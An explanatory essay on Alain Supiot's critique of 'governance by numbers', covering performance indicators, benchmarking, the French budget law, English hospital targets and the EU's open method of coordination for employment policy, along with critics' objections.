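# Alain Supiot on management by objectives, indicators and benchmarking in public policy

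## Who is Alain Supiot, and what does he mean by governance by numbers?

Alain Supiot, born in Nantes in 1949, is a French labour lawyer and legal theorist. He took his doctorate at Bordeaux in 1979 and taught at Poitiers and Nantes. According to the Collège de France's *Alain Supiot*, he held a chair from 2012 to 2019 at the Collège, a Paris institution whose lectures are open to the public. His argument begins in *Homo Juridicus* (2005), on what law does for human beings as such. It continues in *The Spirit of Philadelphia* (2010), where he contrasts the social justice that the International Labour Organization proclaimed in 1944 with a world market without limits. He makes it most fully in two lecture series from 2012 to 2014, which he published as a book in 2015. The English translation, *Governance by Numbers*, appeared in 2017.

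Governance by numbers is Alain Supiot's term for steering people and states by measurable objectives and feedback instead of by common rules. He argues that running public policy this way undermines the law that officials say they are carrying out.

### The terms

Four management terms recur in the argument. Management by objectives means directing people by agreed results and letting them decide how to achieve them. A performance indicator is a number that managers use as a sign of how far people have met an objective. Benchmarking means comparing organisations or countries on common indicators so that each adjusts to the best performer. New Public Management is the reform doctrine, current since the 1980s, that public services should adopt private firms' management methods.

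An invented job centre shows how objectives, indicators and benchmarking fit together. The ministry and the centre's director agree on the objective of getting more of the district's unemployed back into work within six months. Their indicator is the share of jobseekers who leave the register in that time, which stands at 52 per cent. For benchmarking, the ministry publishes the figure for every centre in the country, and the director goes to find out what staff do differently at the best one, which has reached 61 per cent. A minister who thinks that all job centres should work like this, much as a retail chain runs its shops, holds the doctrine of New Public Management.

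Nobody has told the counsellor how to treat the claimant. Under an older arrangement, a regulation would have set out who gets what and after which steps. A claimant who got less could have relied on it in court, which is not possible with the 52 per cent figure.

### A law above the parties

Supiot uses "government by laws" to mean a system in which the same general rules bind everyone, including rulers, and stand above private interests. In *État social et mondialisation*, the summary of his 2012–13 lectures, he finds the idea first in Greece. Around 500 BC the Athenians replaced their old word for law, *thesmos*, which suggests something laid down from outside, with *nomos*, a law that citizens give themselves. Roman jurists added a body of expertise through which every statute had to pass, so law became both a tool of power and a limit on it. In the eleventh century Pope Gregory VII separated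 law from theology, and the West acquired a legal system with its own specialists.

Supiot's main concern here is heteronomy. A rule is heteronomous when it comes from outside those it binds and is not theirs to bargain away. He holds that heteronomy is the first condition of freedom. In the short essay *Governance by numbers in the modern day*, he illustrates this with the Greek assembly as the historian Jean-Pierre Vernant described it, where citizens make their own law but do so from a place that belongs to none of them. The participants form a circle with a sceptre in the middle. Whoever wants to speak steps forward and takes it, and must then say what is right for the city, leaving private interest aside. Afterwards the speaker puts it back and is a private person again.

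Supiot argues that a contract depends on a guarantor outside it. Two people who make a contract each calculate their own advantage. To do so, each must take for granted that the other party is who they claim to be, that the seller owns the goods, and that a promise made today will still bind tomorrow. The contract cannot secure these things by itself, because a clause saying that promises are binding has force only if promises are already binding. Supiot calls the outside guarantor the third-party guarantor, and in modern societies it is the state with its law. It takes charge of what he calls the incalculable, which allows the parties to calculate.

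Supiot adds that the classical liberals knew this. He criticizes the later view that law is itself another product, which firms and individuals may choose by price. In *The public–private relation in the context of today's refeudalization*, Supiot (2013) gives the example of the theory of efficient breach, which holds that a party may break a promise whenever compensating the other side is cheaper than performing. He thinks that once lawyers accept this, a person's word no longer binds anyone.

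One could object that merchants have often kept their bargains without a state to enforce them, because they had reputations to lose and expected to trade again. Supiot can accept this, because in his scheme such merchants live under personal ties instead of a common law, and he fears that everyone else is heading the same way.

He also makes a weaker, historical argument. The Nazi regime claimed to base law on racial biology and the Soviet regime on the laws of history, and both treated statutes as mere instruments of these supposed scientific truths. Supiot concludes that a legal order needs some principles, such as equal human dignity, that nobody has to prove. He may be right, but racial biology is very different from a job centre's figures, and his argument about contracts does not depend on the comparison.

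### Programming people instead of commanding them

Supiot observes at the start of his 2013–14 summary, also called *État social et mondialisation*, that governance by numbers and government by laws share the ideal that rules should come from an impersonal source and not from the will of the powerful. But governance by numbers abandons heteronomy, in which a law stands over people and limits what they may do. Targets work instead through people's own calculations of advantage, so that, in his phrase, governance does not limit freedom but programmes it.

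Supiot means the word "programme" fairly literally. In the industrial age people pictured the state and the factory as clockwork, with the worker as a cog. In 1950 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control through feedback), instead pictured society as a set of units that receive signals and correct themselves in response. In 1954 the management writer Peter Drucker set out management by objectives, in which managers help to set their objectives, measure how far they are from meeting them and adjust without waiting for an order. Drucker thought that a manager who works this way acts as a free person.

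Supiot thinks this manager has only exchanged one kind of control for another. *Escaping Labor Law's Matrix*, a review of the English edition by the labour lawyer Alan Bogg (2019), quotes the passage where Supiot contrasts the subordinated worker, who obeys rules, with the programmed worker, who "reacts to the information reaching him from his environment".

One example is a French regional savings bank, the Caisse d'épargne Rhône-Alpes Sud, which a court in Lyon forbade on 4 September 2012 to manage its staff by benchmarking. The bank continuously compared every branch with the other branches and every employee with the other employees, on screens that all of them could watch. It set no official target, and the only aim was to do better than the rest. The judges observed that nobody could therefore tell at the end of a day whether they had worked properly, since that depended on what the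 others had done. Unlike people following a rule, who may stop once they have complied with it, the bank's employees had no point at which they could stop. The judges described a state of permanent stress.

Supiot credits Drucker with warning that objectives meant for self-control must never become a means of domination. Drucker also did not believe that managers could quantify every objective. In Supiot's account, managers then did what Drucker had warned against. Jacky Fayolle, a statistician at the French statistical office INSEE, finds this account too bleak. In *Vers la fin de l'histoire de la statistique ?* (2016), he objects that firms and public offices also contain people who win recognition and develop skills of their own. The objection has some force against the Lyon example, because Supiot presents the bank as combining every ingredient of governance by numbers. That makes it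 a clear illustration of the concept but a poor guide to the average workplace.

He finds the same structure beyond the workplace. Shareholders set profitability targets for companies, the French parliament built performance measurement into its budget law in 2001, EU governments accept numerical limits on their deficits, and rating agencies grade states. In his view, Soviet planning was halfway to governance by numbers, because planners justified their directives by calculation but still issued them as commands from outside. He also notes that officials who once spoke of rules, judgment, justice and freedom now speak of objectives, evaluation, efficiency and flexibility.

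### Four ways in which numbers gained legal force

Supiot traces the use of numbers as norms back to the Middle Ages, long before computers, and distinguishes four such uses: rendering accounts, administering, judging and legislating.

Supiot regards bookkeeping as the first modern institution to confer legal truth on numbers. Medieval merchants took on a duty to keep accounts, and they did this through double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction twice so that the two sides must balance. Bookkeeping also put everything a merchant used in trade, including estimates of goods still to come, on a single monetary scale.

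States then began to administer by counting their people and their wealth. These counts produced averages, which led to a new idea of what is normal. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet and his successors looked for regularities in marriages, suicides, homicides and bodily traits. Legislators drew opposite lessons from such work. Some took differences in mortality by wealth and working conditions as evidence of social causes, and based early social legislation on them. Others attributed social differences to biology, and on that basis many countries passed eugenic laws and sterilised people they had classed as deviant using statistics.

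The third use is in the courts. A judge gives sworn testimony more weight than an unsworn statement, and an honest citizen's word more weight than a dishonest one's. Leibniz, Bernoulli, Condorcet and Laplace tried to put figures on these weights and compute the probability that a reported fact was true. Supiot remarks that whoever does this calculation has taken over the judge's role as impartial third party.

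People then began using probabilities to decide what the law should be. In the seventeenth century, people considered life insurance an especially nasty kind of gambling because it was a bet on somebody's life. Britain's Gambling Act of 1774 distinguished lawful insurance from void bets by whether the insured had a legitimate interest. By the nineteenth century, governments were encouraging life insurance as the mark of a prudent father. Whether to make smallpox inoculation compulsory was a harder question, because doing so would defeat the disease but kill some of the people inoculated. According to Supiot, most enlightened thinkers of the time were content to decide by the figures. The exception he names is d'Alembert, who argued that calculations from imperfect data could not resolve human problems.

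Supiot does not object to numbers with legal force as such, which would be hard to do given this history. Near the end of the book, in lines that Fayolle quotes, he warns that idolising the law can do as much harm as idolising numbers. He asks that numbers with normative force be subject to the adversarial principle, the rule that those affected by a finding may see and contest the grounds for it. In his view, the new idea is that calculation should replace law as the reason a norm deserves obedience.

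### Why he expects personal allegiance

Supiot expects rule by numbers to lead to ties of personal loyalty rather than to an impersonal world with nobody in charge. People need protection, and if a law that applies equally to all no longer provides it, they will look for it from someone stronger and offer loyalty in return.

Supiot borrows a distinction from Chinese political philosophy between government by laws and government by men. Under government by men, a person's duties depend on his place in a network. He serves those he depends on and counts on the loyalty of those who depend on him. European feudalism was one version, in which a vassal bound himself personally to another man and was granted property that carried obligations to the grantor. Supiot assumes that only a few basic types of legal structure exist, so when one weakens, an older one may reappear in a new form. He says he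 is not predicting a return to the Middle Ages.

Supiot first looks for the feudal pattern in the employment contract. Employees used to exchange a fixed quantity of time for a wage. Employers now want staff who are available and responsive to whatever objectives come up, and in return the law gives employees rights that follow them as persons, such as the right to have their employer maintain their skills. Supiot treats Britain's zero-hours contracts as the extreme case. There were 1.4 million of them in early 2014, including 583,000 for the worker's main job. The example fits only half of the feudal pattern, because zero-hours workers are as available as vassals but receive no equivalent of the vassal's fief, not even a guaranteed day's work.

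Supiot compares a large clothing brand at the head of a supply chain to a suzerain, a feudal overlord with authority over his vassals but none over his vassals' vassals. The brand controls its subcontractors, but in principle it is not legally liable for what happens in their workshops, because they are separate legal persons. This was the case when the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,133 people. Supiot sees something similar in the letter that a government sends to the International Monetary Fund when it accepts the Fund's programme. The letter is not, strictly speaking, a legal contract, and he reads it as an act of allegiance.

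Bogg admits that talk of serfdom and vassalage at first seemed "rather odd and obscure" in a book on labour law. He changed his mind partly because of Greece, where creditors used loan conditions to dismantle constitutionally protected collective labour rights. This shocked labour lawyers, but it is roughly what one should expect if Supiot's theory is right. The Greek case is better evidence that dependence exists than that indicators cause it, since debtors depended on creditors long before there were indicators, and a big buyer can dominate a small supplier without using any.

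### The recent texts

Supiot repeated this diagnosis in Bangkok on 29 June 2025, when he accepted the Bob Hepple Award, a lifetime achievement prize in labour law. The *International Labour Review* published the speech, *Labour law and debt of life*, in January 2026 (Supiot, 2026). It again contrasts the old factory, which treated workers as brainless cogs, with governance by numbers, which treats them as "bipedal computers". It also repeats his claim that people, companies and states without legal guarantees submit to the stronger and subjugate the weaker. Supiot refers to the 2017 book for both points and offers no new evidence about indicators.

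In the lectures, Supiot described ties of allegiance between employers and employees, between firms, and between states and their lenders. In the speech, he extends the theory to electoral politics and uses these ties to explain the success of autocrats. People who have lost all hold over their rulers pledge themselves to a leader who resembles them and promises revenge. He thinks such leaders prolong the market order they appear to oppose.

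The larger addition concerns the remedy. Supiot asks for a "sovereignty of limits", meaning limits on the concentration of wealth as well as geographical and ecological ones, and for a universalism in which cultures learn from one another. The Collège de France's *Alain Supiot publications en ligne* lists a separate 2025 text on the equal dignity of cultures. Most of the speech, though, is about what he calls the debt of life. He argues that the first social bond is descent, not contract, because everyone receives life from parents and owes something to those who come after. His best example is the pay-as-you-go pension, in which today's workers support the retired and count on the next generation to support them. No contract could create that obligation, since some of the parties are not yet born. The speech thus adds parents and descendants as a second source of heteronomy, the rule that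 nobody may bargain away, which the lectures had traced to the republic and its founding principles.

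## How do objectives and indicators change the rules they are meant to serve?

Supiot holds that officials who manage a rule through targets end up obeying something other than the rule. This happens through four substitutions, none of which looks alarming at the time.

French criminal procedure, for example, requires police officers to accept a victim's complaint, however poor the chances of solving the case, so that people who suffer an offence can turn to the law. A ministry first restates that purpose as an objective, to solve more crime. To measure this, it chooses the share of recorded offences that officers clear up. Superiors compare stations on this share, so officers come to treat raising it as their job. Calculation finally replaces judgement when a commander deciding whether to put two detectives on a difficult burglary considers how the case would affect the clear-up rate instead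 of what the police owe the victim.

Supiot explains the middle of this sequence by the two meanings of "objective". As a noun it means a goal somebody has chosen, and as an adjective it describes a judgement that does not depend on who makes it. When officials express the goal as a figure, the two meanings merge, and people take the indicator for the objective itself. The ministry made a political choice when it counted clear-ups rather than how long victims wait for an answer, but the station's score now looks like a plain fact about the station. Supiot also thinks that the management cycle of objective, action and evaluation only appears to have three parts. In practice a person faces an indicator, with nobody outside the two to act as a judge.

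### Gaming the figure and losing the duty

Suppose a police station records 100 offences in a year and clears up 30, a rate of 30 per cent. If officers had talked the victims in 20 hard cases out of filing a complaint, the station would have cleared up 30 of 80, or 37.5 per cent, without solving any more cases.

Economists would call this Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The clear-up rate was a fair sign of good detective work as long as nobody had a reason to manipulate it. The usual remedy is to send auditors to check whether officers record what victims report.

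Supiot's claim applies even if the auditors succeed and officers record all 100 offences. The officers also search more young people for cannabis and catch 20 in possession. Each of these offences counts as solved, because catching someone in possession identifies the offender. The station therefore clears up 50 of 120 offences, nearly 42 per cent, and every entry is true. The burglary victims, however, get less of the officers' time than before. The duty towards them is still in the code and nobody has openly broken it, but officers have stopped consulting it when they decide what to do.

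No audit would detect this loss, so it is harder to prove than gaming, where false records leave traces. To show that a duty has lost its meaning, a researcher would need to know how officers justified their choices before the indicator existed, and they may well have neglected burglaries they had little hope of solving then too.

### Who draws the map

Supiot describes the whole process as a map replacing the territory. Bogg interprets the territory as the world in which people leave their mark through work and democratic politics, and the map as metrics, targets and statistics. The clear-up rates on the commander's screen are part of the map.

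Martineau (2015), in *La carte, le territoire et les outils de gestion*, makes the same comparison more sympathetically. Maps and management tools both simplify reality so that a traveller or a manager can find the way. A map as detailed as the country would be useless, so simplification cannot be a fault in itself. A better reason to worry about management tools is that, unlike maps, they can change what they describe. Police officers, for example, change what they do when a ministry counts it.

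The political scientist Isabelle Bruno and the sociologist Emmanuel Didier explain in the introduction to their book *Benchmarking* (2013) that the word comes from surveying. The "bench" was a mark that a surveyor cut into stone to fix the measuring instrument, and managers later borrowed the term for comparing performance. Unlike a mark in stone, however, the reference point for organisations that compare themselves with the best performer moves every time that performer improves.

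Supiot also objects to the way experts define statistical categories. In passages of his 2015 book that Fayolle quotes in *« La gouvernance par les nombres » est-elle la fin de l'histoire de la statistique ?*, he writes that statistical classification takes place "in the shadows", without procedural rules comparable to those of law. He concludes that those who make the numbers gain immense power. When a court decides whether a courier is an employee, for example, the courier and the company both argue their case, the judge gives reasons and the loser can usually appeal. A jobseeker on a two-week training course has no hearing when statisticians decide whether to count them as unemployed.

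Bogg gives the British example of the Taylor Review, a report on working practices that the government commissioned and published in 2017. It recommended online tools to help people find out whether they count as employees. Bogg imagines officials then giving each feature of a job a numerical value and adding up a score. Such a score would make the political decision about who has employment rights look like a technical exercise.

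People can interpret even an accurate figure in opposite ways. La Vie des idées (2008), a French online review, cites a case from a 2005 parliamentary report by Jean Arthuis, in which the national police and the gendarmerie, France's other police force, used the same indicator. The police counted a rise as success because it showed that they were choosing better whom to check, while the gendarmes counted a fall as success because it showed that their presence deterred offenders. Members of parliament had to ask for a single interpretation. The indicator became useless as a common standard without either force having to cheat, and only an argument about policing could settle which reading was right.

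### Drucker, the French budget and the Soviet plan

Supiot treats Peter Drucker more kindly than one might expect. Drucker considered self-control stricter and more exact than control from outside, and expected managers to want to do their best instead of just enough. Supiot notes that Drucker warned about domination and quantification, and also called it irrational to pursue a single objective instead of using one's judgement. Supiot thinks managers made this mistake too.

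This leaves Supiot's position somewhat unstable. His praise for Drucker's warnings fits the view that managers merely misapplied Drucker, and that a careful organisation could use objectives without harm. But he also says that the merging of indicator and objective is inherent in governance, in which case care would not prevent the harm. His argument about law needs something closer to this second view.

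The French organic law on budgeting, known as the LOLF, is a large test case. Parliament adopted it in 2001, and it took full effect on 1 January 2006. Chatelain and Sponem (2009) describe how it works. The older budget classified money by type of expense, such as staff or running costs, and an outside controller approved operations before officials committed the money. The LOLF also divides spending by purpose, into missions, programmes and actions. Each programme has a strategy, objectives, indicators and target results, which officials draw up at the minister's instigation. Control now comes after the spending and concerns results. Every year, parliament receives a performance plan and later a performance report for each programme.

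On paper this is close to what Drucker proposed, since managers answer for results and gain some freedom over means. The École de Paris du management, a forum where managers and researchers discuss such reforms, reported in 2006 that members of parliament and the media agreed on the principles. State officials were less sure. They had trouble defining quantified objectives and finding relevant indicators, and the monitoring systems were complicated. Some senior officials in the ministries' local offices later felt that earmarked funds and constant reporting left them less room for manoeuvre than before.

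Supiot counts the LOLF and the general review of public policies (RGPP) as the main French expressions of New Public Management. The government launched the RGPP in 2007 to cut costs and reorganise the administration, and its best-known rule was to replace only one in two retiring civil servants. That rule gave a number the force of a norm more directly than most LOLF indicators did. It set how many staff ministries had to lose without specifying which duties the state no longer owed to citizens.

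Supiot's comparison with the Soviet Union is more than polemic. Chatelain and Sponem (2008) ask in a heading whether the LOLF lies between managerialism and Soviet planning. Supiot recalls that Lenin wanted to merge state and factory through a scientific organisation of labour inspired by Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who divided factory work into timed movements. He adds that Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, appeared on the official chart of the country's scientific and technical bodies. This classification treated economic decisions as scientific questions, which voters would have no role in deciding.

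Fayolle, who worked with eastern European statistical offices after 1990, describes the outcome of Soviet planning differently. Soviet statisticians were supposed both to describe the economy and to check whether enterprises had fulfilled the plan. Enterprises and ministries therefore bargained over the figures, and the system came to depend on the resulting gaps and biases. By the end, officials bargained over statistics as thoroughly as they did over law. This corrects Supiot's view that numbers ruled the Soviet economy. People with power controlled the numbers, and honest statistics needed the protection of law as much as citizens did.

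### Evidence from public services

The best-known evidence on targets comes from the English health service. In *What's measured is what matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied the years in which the government rated each hospital and ambulance trust from zero to three stars, largely for meeting targets. Failing managers risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood compared the reported results with the findings of auditors and inspectors, and they too drew a parallel with Soviet planning.

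The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. But some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Ambulance crews had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times to fall below the limit. These are cases of Goodhart's law. An eye hospital's conduct comes closer to what Supiot fears. It met the target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost vision over two years. Its figures for new patients could be accurate even though it no longer took its duty to existing patients into account.

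A newer study of the four-hour target points the other way. In the working paper *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye compared the pattern of waiting times around the limit with an estimate of what it would have been without the target. They found that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by about 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by about 14 per cent. It also distorted medical decisions, because doctors admitted more patients to expensive hospital beds. Supiot's account does not obviously explain how a crude target could save lives. One explanation is that delay itself harms emergency patients, so this indicator is very close to its purpose, whereas a clear-up rate is much further from what the police owe a victim. If that is right, the damage depends on how far an indicator is from its purpose, and people can investigate it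 case by case.

In France, Bruno and Didier studied benchmarking in the police, hospitals and universities. They describe a pressure that uses people's own initiative and under which they have never done enough, much as the Lyon judges found in the savings bank. Case studies like these can show how the pressure works, but not how often it makes a service worse. The English studies are more useful for that.

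### A statistician and a labour lawyer object

Fayolle thinks Supiot blames technocratic management for too many troubles. In France and the United States, for example, politicians have fought for years over how far to extend health insurance guarantees. Technocratic management gains ground when such conflicts block legislation, so it may be a result of weak politics as well as a cause. Evaluation has also advanced unevenly, and its keenest supporters complain that ministers will not adopt it.

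Fayolle also objects that Supiot lumps together methods with different uses, from full counts and sample surveys to probability theory and econometrics. Supiot sees a temptation to treat the statistically normal as a norm that people must follow. But statisticians study spread as well as averages, and going from a distribution to a binding norm is not a statistical step. Fayolle points out that most French people with a religious affiliation are Catholic, yet nobody infers that Catholicism should replace the secular laws.

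Fayolle's strongest complaint is about a rule in Supiot's book that would limit quantification in the social sciences to what people can count exactly, and never permit models that extrapolate general laws from partial measurements of varied facts. Fayolle compares this to banning abstract painting on the grounds that only figurative painting has any relation to reality. Read strictly, the rule would exclude unemployment estimates from sample surveys, which labour lawyers such as Supiot need as much as anyone. Researchers can instead state the limits of their conclusions and publish their data and methods, so that others can challenge them.

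The history of the welfare state also poses a problem for Supiot's argument. Fayolle observes that after 1945 France developed national accounts and economic planning alongside social protection, and calls this an enlightened, technocratic form of governance by numbers. Yet Supiot defends the social justice of that period. He could reply that planners then used figures to pursue aims set by law, but in that case how many numbers a government uses matters much less than who sets the aims.

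Citizens can also use numbers against the state. In spring 2009, one French protest movement made resistance to quantitative evaluation a main slogan, while other campaigners demanded more statistics on environmental damage, women's unpaid work and the social effects of inequality. La Vie des idées' *Fighting over Numbers*, a review of two books on the politics of statistics, finds that their authors want to resist domination by numbers without giving up counting. It quotes the conclusion that "numbers are neat" from Pénombre, an association that criticises the use of figures in public debate.

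Bogg's reservations are more about law than statistics. Supiot treats two 2007 EU court rulings, *Viking* and *Laval*, as proof that judges now assess social rights by their economic effects. In both cases the court limited industrial action that interfered with a company's freedom to operate across borders. Bogg also dislikes the outcome, but he sees in the cases a conflict between workers in richer and poorer member states as well as between workers and capital. He adds that the same court has used the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to strengthen workers' rights over working time.

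Bogg also finds Supiot "too categorical" about the decline of the state and of law. Nationalist politics in Hungary, Poland, Italy and Britain has reasserted the state's coercive power, often through legislation. Courts also still protect workers under the general law. In 2019, for example, an appeal court in Ontario refused to enforce a contract that required an Uber driver to arbitrate in the Netherlands. Bogg therefore reads the book as the beginning of a research project, and researchers still have to examine its central claims in actual workplaces.

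### Letting people contest the numbers

Supiot proposes applying the adversarial principle to numbers with legal force, a milder remedy than his diagnosis suggests. Fayolle fully endorses the proposal and adds that French statisticians already debate their definitions with outsiders in the Conseil national de l'information statistique, a consultative council.

At the invented police station, the ministry would have to publish its rules for recording offences. Victims' groups and police unions could then go to someone independent of the ministry to dispute the missing 20 complaints or the weight of cannabis cases in the rate. Similarly, Bogg wants workers, through their representative organisations, to contest and shape the metrics in the British government's plan to measure the quality of work.

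French judges have been reluctant to take on this role in public management. *Peut-on discipliner le pouvoir ?* (2016) finds that the constitutional and administrative courts have been extremely cautious in applying three reforms, including the LOLF. The judges strike down manifest irrationality but avoid imposing any particular kind of rationality on the government. Labour judges have gone further. Supiot reports that the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for private disputes, accepts that a management method can amount to harassment even if nobody intends harm. It also allows judges to suspend ways of organising work that endanger employees' mental health.

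A hearing about a figure does not by itself restore the duty behind it, since all sides may correct the clear-up rate and still treat it as the goal. It helps when the right exists independently of the number. Bogg discusses such a case in Britain, where the Supreme Court in 2017 struck down the fees workers had to pay to bring employment tribunal claims. The judges relied partly on statistics showing that claims had fallen by roughly two thirds after the government introduced the fees. They used the figure as evidence that people had lost access to justice, and the government could dispute the figure in open court.

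## What happens when the EU steers employment policy by targets and comparison?

The European Union, unlike a ministry that sets targets for its police stations, has little power to give orders on employment policy, which its member states have kept for themselves. Since 1997 it has steered them with guidelines, indicators and comparison, and in 2000 EU leaders named this procedure the open method of coordination. Supiot sees it as a way to put pressure on states without passing any law.

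### The yearly cycle

In the consolidated Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2020), Articles 145 to 150 cover employment. Article 145 commits the Union and its members to work towards a coordinated strategy, and Article 148 sets out a yearly cycle. The Council, where national ministers meet, adopts guidelines proposed by the Commission, the EU's executive. Governments must take the guidelines into account and report on their main measures. The Council examines the reports and may address recommendations to a government. The Council and Commission then report jointly to the heads of government. These articles contain no penalty for ignoring a recommendation, and Article 149 bars the EU's supporting measures from harmonising national laws.

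They do not mention indicators either. Member states approved a list of them separately, and *La politique des indicateurs*, by the French economist Robert Salais (2003), describes how the comparison worked in the early years. The main indicators were employment rates, mostly from the EU's statistical office, Eurostat. Others counted what governments did for the unemployed, such as how many young people started an individual action plan within six months of losing work. National administrations supplied these figures, and the Commission did not check them. The Commission compared each country with the average of the three or four best performers, and the joint report gave each country a page showing how far it fell short.

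At Lisbon in March 2000, EU leaders set targets for 2010 of 70 per cent employment among people aged 15 to 64 and 60 per cent among women. A year later in Stockholm, they added a target of 50 per cent for people aged 55 to 64. Women's employment started from an average of 51 per cent, nine points below the target, according to Helen Bower's summary of the Commission's 2002 report on the strategy.

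The EU missed all three targets. *Lisbon post 2010* (2009), by the Dutch economic policy institute CPB, reports that the overall employment rate rose from 62 per cent in 2000 to 66 per cent in 2008, mainly because more women and older people were working. After the financial crisis hit, Eurostat's figures for 2010 were about 64 per cent overall, 58 per cent for women and 46 per cent for older workers. National rates varied widely. The European Commission's *Employment rates in EU Member States in 2009* gives 75.7 per cent for Denmark and 61.6 per cent for Belgium. Estonia's rate had fallen by 6.3 points in a single year and Ireland's by 5.7. Swings that large come from the economy, not from guidelines, so a country's employment rate was a poor measure of its government's policy.

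### Supiot's charge and the Court's rulings

In his article on refeudalization, Supiot writes that the member states' welfare and tax systems began competing after the post-communist countries joined, "as recommended by the open method of coordination". He calls this a "soft" pressure to compete, which is not legislation and works together with pressure from the EU's Court of Justice. He sees both as part of a market of legal rules, where national laws compete for firms.

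The rulings are easier to assess. In *Viking* (2007), a Finnish ferry company wanted to move a ship to the Estonian register to pay the crew less, and the seamen's union threatened to strike. In *Laval*, decided a week later, Swedish unions had blockaded a building site to make a Latvian contractor sign a Swedish collective agreement. The Court held that unions must justify such interference with a company's freedom. It left national judges to weigh the justification in *Viking* and rejected it in *Laval*. In *Rüffert* (2008), it ruled that the German state of Lower Saxony could not make contractors on public building works pay the wages in the local collective agreement.

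These judgments fit Supiot's description fairly well, because they let firms pay one country's lower wages while operating in another. He goes too far when he writes that the Court in principle outlawed strikes against relocation. The judges in *Viking* recognised strike action as a fundamental right, but allowed a union to strike against a relocation only if jobs or working conditions are under serious threat and milder means are not enough, which is a hard test to meet.

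The open method, by contrast, gives a firm no right to choose the cheaper country's rules. The Court based its judgments on the treaties' market freedoms and would have reached them without the open method. Low taxes and weak social protection also do not guarantee a good place in the comparison. Denmark had some of the highest taxes in Europe and was well above the Lisbon target in 2009.

Salais's account of why EU institutions wanted the method gives Supiot's charge more support. Countries that share a currency cannot devalue it, and the EU's deficit limits leave them little room to raise spending in a recession, so wages and employment have to adjust instead. The European Central Bank and the finance ministers therefore wanted flexible labour markets, but only national governments could change national labour law. Comparison was a way to coordinate reforms that nobody at EU level could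 enact. On this account, the method did push policy in roughly the direction Supiot complains of.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf explained the link between the open method and the rulings more precisely in *The European Social Model* (2002), five years before *Viking*. Market freedoms have the force of higher law in the EU, and judges can use them to set national labour law aside. Social aims that governments agree through the open method lack that force, so nobody can invoke them against the market freedoms. This is a better argument than Supiot's own because it doesn't require the method to create the competition. The method is at fault for taking the place of a social law that workers could have used against the companies' freedoms.

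### A higher rate for the same work

Salais objects to the employment rate itself. At Lisbon, EU leaders set no target for unemployment, and every job counts equally toward their employment targets, whatever its hours or contract. Under the standard international definition, anyone who worked for pay for at least one hour in the survey week counts as employed.

Suppose 65 out of 100 adults work full time, for 40 hours a week. The employment rate is 65 per cent and together they work 2,600 hours. Employers then split ten of these jobs into twenty half-time ones. Now 55 people work full time and 20 work half time, so the employment rate is 75 per cent, above the Lisbon target, but the total is still 2,600 hours. The change has some value, because ten more people have a job and a few of them may want only 20 hours. But ten others have lost half their wages, which the employment rate does not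 reflect.

Real comparisons have the same problem. In 2001, 65.1 per cent of British women and 56.1 per cent of French women had a job. Salais reports that after a correction for part-time work the figures were 50.2 and 50 per cent. The correction moved France from tenth place to seventh. The EU published a full-time equivalent rate for the whole working-age population, but its annual reports continued to compare countries mainly by the uncorrected rate.

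He finds similar weaknesses in the unemployment figures. In many countries, jobseekers who start a training course leave the register, and if they come back without work the employment office counts them as new. Recorded long-term unemployment therefore falls even though none of them has found a job. Britain's New Deal for young people required participants to choose one of the options offered, which guaranteed a perfect score for "activation" whatever happened to them. Belgian officials had counted people as back in work only if the job lasted two months, but reportedly dropped this condition to improve the country's ranking when it came out near the bottom.

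The list also measured how fast people left unemployment but not how easily people in work could lose their jobs. If short contracts make people both find and lose jobs faster, more people pass through a job each year but unemployment stays the same.

Salais compares the result to a cooperative game. Governments adjust their schemes to improve their scores and the Commission can report progress, but neither has much reason to ask whether employment has improved. In his account, officials want to help the unemployed but also have a fixed budget and need good figures, and he does not accuse them of cheating. His argument is close to Supiot's point that an indicator can replace the purpose behind it. Salais had been one of the two economists in the expert group on the future of work that Supiot led for the Commission, which Supiot (2015) recalls in an interview with the journal *Droit ouvrier*.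 Salais therefore does not provide independent support for Supiot's theory, but his calculation about part-time work does not depend on that theory.

### Learning by comparison

The American scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin defend such methods in *Learning from Difference* (2008). In their view, neither a national government nor the Commission knows in advance which policy will work, so governments should agree on broad aims, try their own ways of reaching them, and report and explain the results to each other. They then revise the aims and indicators together. A poor score is useful in this scheme because the government has to account for it and may have a good explanation. This partly answers Supiot's complaint that people face an indicator with no judge in between, although the judges here are other governments, not the unemployed.

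Defenders also argue that the realistic alternative was no common policy at all. When the strategy began in 1997, governments wanted to show voters that they were doing something about unemployment, but they refused to let the EU legislate on it. This argument is weaker now than it was then, because binding social law was evidently possible once enough governments wanted it. In 2018 the EU revised its law on posted workers, whom employers send temporarily to another member state. The revision partly addressed the *Laval* judgment by giving these workers a right to the host country's mandatory pay, not just its minimum rates. In 2022 the EU adopted a directive on adequate minimum wages, and the Court of Justice upheld most of it in November 2025.

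Salais doubts that much learning took place. Firms invented benchmarking. They can usually agree on what they want, find out what a competitor does better and tell their staff to copy it. But employment policies have several conflicting aims, and it is seldom clear which practice produced a good figure. Learning also needs open debate, yet the committees met in private and their expert members had unclear mandates. A French official described the ministers' Council as a rubber stamp for what the committees had already settled.

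National studies, including those Zeitlin and Philippe Pochet collected in *The Open Method of Co-ordination in Action* (2005), give the defenders modest support. Ministries had begun to work together more closely and to use the EU's vocabulary of activation, prevention and lifelong learning. There was much less evidence that governments had copied one another's policies, and they often cited the EU guidelines in support of reforms they already favoured. The Swedish sociologist Kerstin Jacobsson had expected this sort of influence in 2002, when she described how the method works through shared concepts, indicators and knowledge.

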